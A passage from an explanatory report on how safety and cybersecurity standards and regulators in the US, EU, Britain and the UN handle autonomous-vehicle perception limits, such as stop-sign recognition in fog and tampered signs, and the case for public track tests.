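Someone must then measure these quantities, which can be difficult. A visibility sensor at an airport may be miles from the street in question, and a car can't easily measure friction until it brakes. A NIST-funded Virginia Tech project, *Quantifying the Operating Conditions of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Vehicles*, built a first tool for describing operating conditions in numbers.

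Most public test material doesn't fit such a table. Neither CARLA's fog settings nor ACDC's foggy images come with a visibility in metres, so a tester can't tell which fall within a 100-metre limit. NIST's planned dataset would be much more useful if it included a measured visibility for each foggy recording.

The OES is less help against attacks, because no gauge tells a car whether someone has tampered with the next sign.

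### Fog belongs to safety, stickers to security

The main standard for failures such as the one in fog is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the standard as covering hazards from a function that works correctly but is inadequate, including limits in perception. The older ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera. Under ISO 21448, a company looks for the conditions that trigger a hazard, tests the known ones, and argues that the hazards it hasn't found are rare enough. ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats.

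Those threats fall under ISO/SAE 21434. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarises the standard as covering security engineering over a vehicle's whole life, from threat analysis to verification. A company lists what it needs to protect, works out how an attacker could damage it, and rates each attack by its harm and feasibility. Feasibility can depend on the time, expertise, equipment and access that an attacker needs. A team could assess a doctored stop sign this way without any change to the standard, but only if someone identifies it as a threat. It could be missed because the safety team may treat it as a security matter while the security team spends its time on networks and software updates.

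UN Regulation 155 makes vehicle cybersecurity a legal requirement in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. The manufacturer needs an approved system for managing cyber risk and must test its protections, and the approval authority or its technical service tests a vehicle to check a sample of them. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, which is a different kind of attack from a printed pattern on a street sign.

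ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Companies use it alongside the safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and which ones they need depends on the product. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for AI that estimates battery charge, because the task involves no complex sensors. A camera that reads signs also needs ISO 21448.

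ISO/PAS 8800 is the standard most relevant to datasets. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Qualcomm turn its guidance into measurable requirements and trace each safety requirement to figures about the data. For fog, the requirements might set a minimum number of stop signs at each level of visibility and forbid splitting images from one drive between the training and test sets. The X-CAR retraining experiment would break the second rule because it took training and test images from the same drives.

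UL 4600 covers the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company has to make claims, support them with evidence and show why the evidence is sufficient, but the standard doesn't prescribe tests or scores. The company also needs a security plan, though UL 4600 leaves the technical details of security to other standards.

| Standard | What it asks of perception evidence | Fog | Doctored sign |
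|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Known triggering conditions, and an argument about unknown ones | Central | Out of scope |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Threats, feasible attacks and verified protections | Not its subject | Covered if the company lists it |
| UN Regulation 155 | An audited process and tested protections | Not its subject | No specific test |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements for AI models and their data | Through data coverage | Depends on the security analysis |
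| UL 4600 | A complete argument with its evidence | Must be in the argument | Through the security plan |

### A safety case built on a benchmark

Suppose the company wants to show that its car stops for stop signs at 30 mph when visibility is at least 100 metres, and its main evidence is a public benchmark, invented for this example.

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system recognises 98% of signs from at least 35 m | 392 of 400 separate approaches in the benchmark |
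| 2 | From 35 m, the car can stop | Braking tests on a damp road |
| 3 (weakest) | The benchmark's fog is like the fog that this car's cameras will record | Engineering judgement |
| 4 | The car detects visibility below 100 m and stops driving | Fog-chamber and road tests |
| 5 | The remaining misses cause few enough crashes | Risk calculation |

Step 3 is the weakest because nothing in the benchmark supports it. The benchmark images come from another camera at another height, probably in another city, and perhaps in thinner fog. More of them would narrow the uncertainty in step 1, where the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 4%, but would not support step 3. The company could get the missing evidence by driving its own car past a few hundred signs in local fog. Those drives would then be the main evidence, and the benchmark would serve as a cross-check.

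Step 5 has a different problem, which is that the benchmark doesn't measure how often the rest of the car recovers when it recognises a sign too late. Suppose the fleet passes 50,000 stop signs in fog each year and recognises 98% of them in time, but the other 1,000 too late. If the car fails to recover in one of every 20 late cases, and cross traffic is in the way one time in 50, the fleet has one crash a year. If the car never recovers, the fleet has 20. The same 98% could therefore be acceptable or terrible, depending on the recovery rate.

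*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a similar criticism of ISO/PAS 8800. The standard assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each AI component, but no one has done this for systems that drive without constant supervision. Without that step, the company's choice of 98% isn't based on the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle.

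A published example shows how quickly cautious assumptions compound. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) divides its data into ten groups and excludes two that fall outside the ODD. Misperceptions still occur at a rate of about 23% in the other eight. The calculation then assumes a safety-critical situation every 500 metres and a crash after every hazardous misperception. Combined with the 23% rate, these assumptions imply a crash about every two kilometres. A human safety expert has to review how the result compares with the chosen limit. The estimate is far too pessimistic to describe real driving, but making it less so requires evidence about recovery, as in step 5.

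Missing detail in the evidence also limits what a company can claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) argues this for fleet data, and notes that assessors often have to work with incomplete records. If a log records that the car drove 10,000 miles in fog but not how thick the fog was, it can't support a claim about driving in 100 metres of visibility.

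The argument in the table also assumes that nobody has tampered with the sign. It would need a separate branch, with its own threat analysis and attack tests, to address stickers placed on the sign.

### The Cybercab and the American system

In most of the world, a government body reviews a new car before it goes on sale. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Those standards cover things like brakes, lights and mirrors. No federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

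Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an examination covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the process and data behind Tesla's certification, including how much Tesla relied on its own conclusion that some federal motor vehicle safety standards don't apply to the car.

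One standard requires a foot control to operate the service brakes, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's Cybercab, a car with no pedals. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, to be answered under oath. It asked whether compliance was based on physical tests, simulation or engineering analysis, and Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven* reports that it also asked about the fleet's cities, speeds and road limits. Tesla can be fined up to $27,874 a day for an incomplete answer, to a maximum of about $139 million.

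Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's public response was one sentence declaring the whole file confidential business information. The public otherwise received only the 30-page guide for emergency crews. NHTSA's chief counsel can require a public version. The agency had announced no finding of non-compliance by early November, and it appears to have announced none by early December.

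As an alternative to self-certification, NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year from standards they don't meet. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* reports that Amazon's Zoox received a temporary exemption for the commercial service it began in July 2026. Zoox's report on its car's encounter with smoke showed that an exemption can bring more openness than self-certification.

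Even a complete public answer from Tesla might contain little information about how its car performs in fog. The examination covers whether the car meets standards written for human drivers, and a car with legal brakes could still fail to detect a stop sign. If poor perception creates an unreasonable risk, NHTSA can seek a recall, but usually only after something has gone wrong. It has begun work on eight new rules, including rules for brake pedals, wipers, lights and mirrors, and the existing standards remain in force until it finishes.

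States decide who may operate on their roads, and some consider perception limits before deployment. California issues separate permits for testing and deployment. Under rules it adopted in 2018 and has since been revising, a company applying to deploy must name the conditions, such as fog, snow or wet roads, in which its cars can't operate reliably. It must also certify that the cars can detect and respond to cyberattacks. A 2025 Texas law introduced state authorisation for commercial driverless service, based largely on the company's own statements. A company whose cars can't reliably recognise stop signs in fog would have to disclose that limit to California, but it wouldn't have to pass a state fog test.

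### Approval before deployment

The EU's rules come closer to covering the fog result directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in automated parking. It defines operational safety to include missed detections and disturbances such as fog, rain and sunlight, and gives glare from a low sun as an example of a critical scenario. The manufacturer must describe the ODD, the scenarios it selected, its acceptance criteria and what the car does when conditions exceed the ODD. A national approval authority or its technical service then assesses the system. The European Commission has amended the regulation, and the current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026.

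The EU defines unreasonable risk by comparing the automated vehicle with a manually driven one in similar service within the ODD. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter benchmark of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. It also makes an authorised company legally responsible for how the car drives. Most of the Act's approval system still depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 and brought forward permits for pilot passenger services to spring 2026.

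The UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, in two versions with different legal effects. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and Britain. Members that apply the Regulation recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into national law. According to the Federal Register, a country that decides it can't adopt the regulation is expected to give written notice.

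Neither version was binding on manufacturers in early December. Members of the 1958 agreement had six months from 30 July to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185, which fails only if more than one fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026). The agreement has 62 members, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 would have to object. The members who voted in June were unanimous, so the draft will probably take effect in January 2027, as UN officials expect.

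| Jurisdiction | Who decides before deployment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US, federal | The manufacturer certifies its own car | Older standards in force, new rules in preparation |
| US states | A state agency, where a permit is needed | Varies by state |
| EU | A national approval authority | In force since 2022, later amended |
| Britain | The government, on a company's application | Act passed, full system planned for 2027 |
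| UN Regulation | An approval authority in a participating country | Adopted by vote, objection period still open |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Each country under its own law | Adopted, awaiting national rules |

The UN versions share technical requirements. Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, submit a safety case, and monitor their cars after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on documentation and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A separate guidance document partly determines how much evidence is enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the drafters still expected to restructure that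 document for a meeting in September.

None of these regimes appears to require a test with an altered sign, a projected image or any other manipulation of the road scene. UN Regulation 155 comes closest, because it requires an authority to test security measures, with a focus on high risks. The new UN rules also require cybersecurity, and they have regulators check that a manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Given the published attacks, an authority could reasonably consider an altered stop sign foreseeable and ask for a test, but it can decide not to.

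### The case for a public test

NIST leaves the acceptable score to regulators and industry. The UN rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but don't specify the distance at which it must recognise a sign in fog. In practice the manufacturer proposes such thresholds, and an authority accepts or questions them in a review that outsiders may never see. A public test would let outsiders see at least one of them.

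A public test would also let people compare cars. A city choosing between two robotaxi companies could learn that, in the same fog, one company's car recognises a stop sign from 45 metres and the other's from 20. Researchers could check whether the test is any good, which they can't do with a confidential file. Companies would also learn from each other's failures. Zoox's fix for smoke reached only its own cars, while a public set of smoke scenes could help every operator. Schlenoff and colleagues report that participants in NIST's 2023 workshop wanted open datasets to support technical standards.

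The best-known objection is that companies will tune their cars to the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced emissions only during it. An autonomous vehicle company could raise its score without such blatant cheating, simply by training on the public images.

Public recordings also can't properly test most real cars. A robotaxi with a dozen cameras, lidar and radar needs matching data from all of them, and testing it on images from one university's front camera would put it at a disadvantage unrelated to the road conditions. If the company tests only its camera model instead, the score leaves out the sensors it added to deal with fog.

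Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some test results secret. Detailed scores by distance, weather and object could reveal weaknesses to competitors. Attackers could use the same scores to choose a target and the conditions in which to attack it, such as fog, and could print any published attack patterns as they are.

A hidden test set would solve part of the first problem. An independent body would publish sample scenes and the scoring rules, keep the real test scenes secret, and limit how often a company may submit. It would have to replace the scenes regularly, because companies would learn something about them from every score. But hidden recordings still don't match a car's sensors. The company would also have to either hand over its software or receive the hidden data.

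Recreating the scene physically on a closed track works better. An authority could produce fog of measured visibility, put up a stop sign and watch whether the complete car stops, using its own sensors. The authority wouldn't need the car's code. Because this is a performance test, it needn't conflict with the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements (AAMVA, 2026). The authority could publish the method and choose the exact speed, sign position and visibility at random on the day of the test.

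Such a test would be far too small to establish that a car is safe. Sixty different approaches without a miss would show only that the failure rate is probably below 5%. But the test would still catch a car that can't detect the sign until it is 13 metres away. A public test is therefore easier to defend as a minimum that every car must pass than as a replacement for the safety case.

Black-box testing can make a car look safer from attack than it is. If testers only try patterns designed on other models, most will probably fail, as they did on the production cars on the parking roof, but an attacker who buys or borrows a similar car can keep trying. The testers would need comparable time with the car to search for patterns that work on it. They could report the success rate immediately, send the patterns to the manufacturer, and publish them once it has had time to fix the problem.

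The authority would also have to decide how long a pass remains valid. A Waymo software release in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault into cars that had been driving for years. A full track test before every release could delay urgent fixes, so requiring a short repeat test for ordinary updates and a full one after major changes seems more workable.
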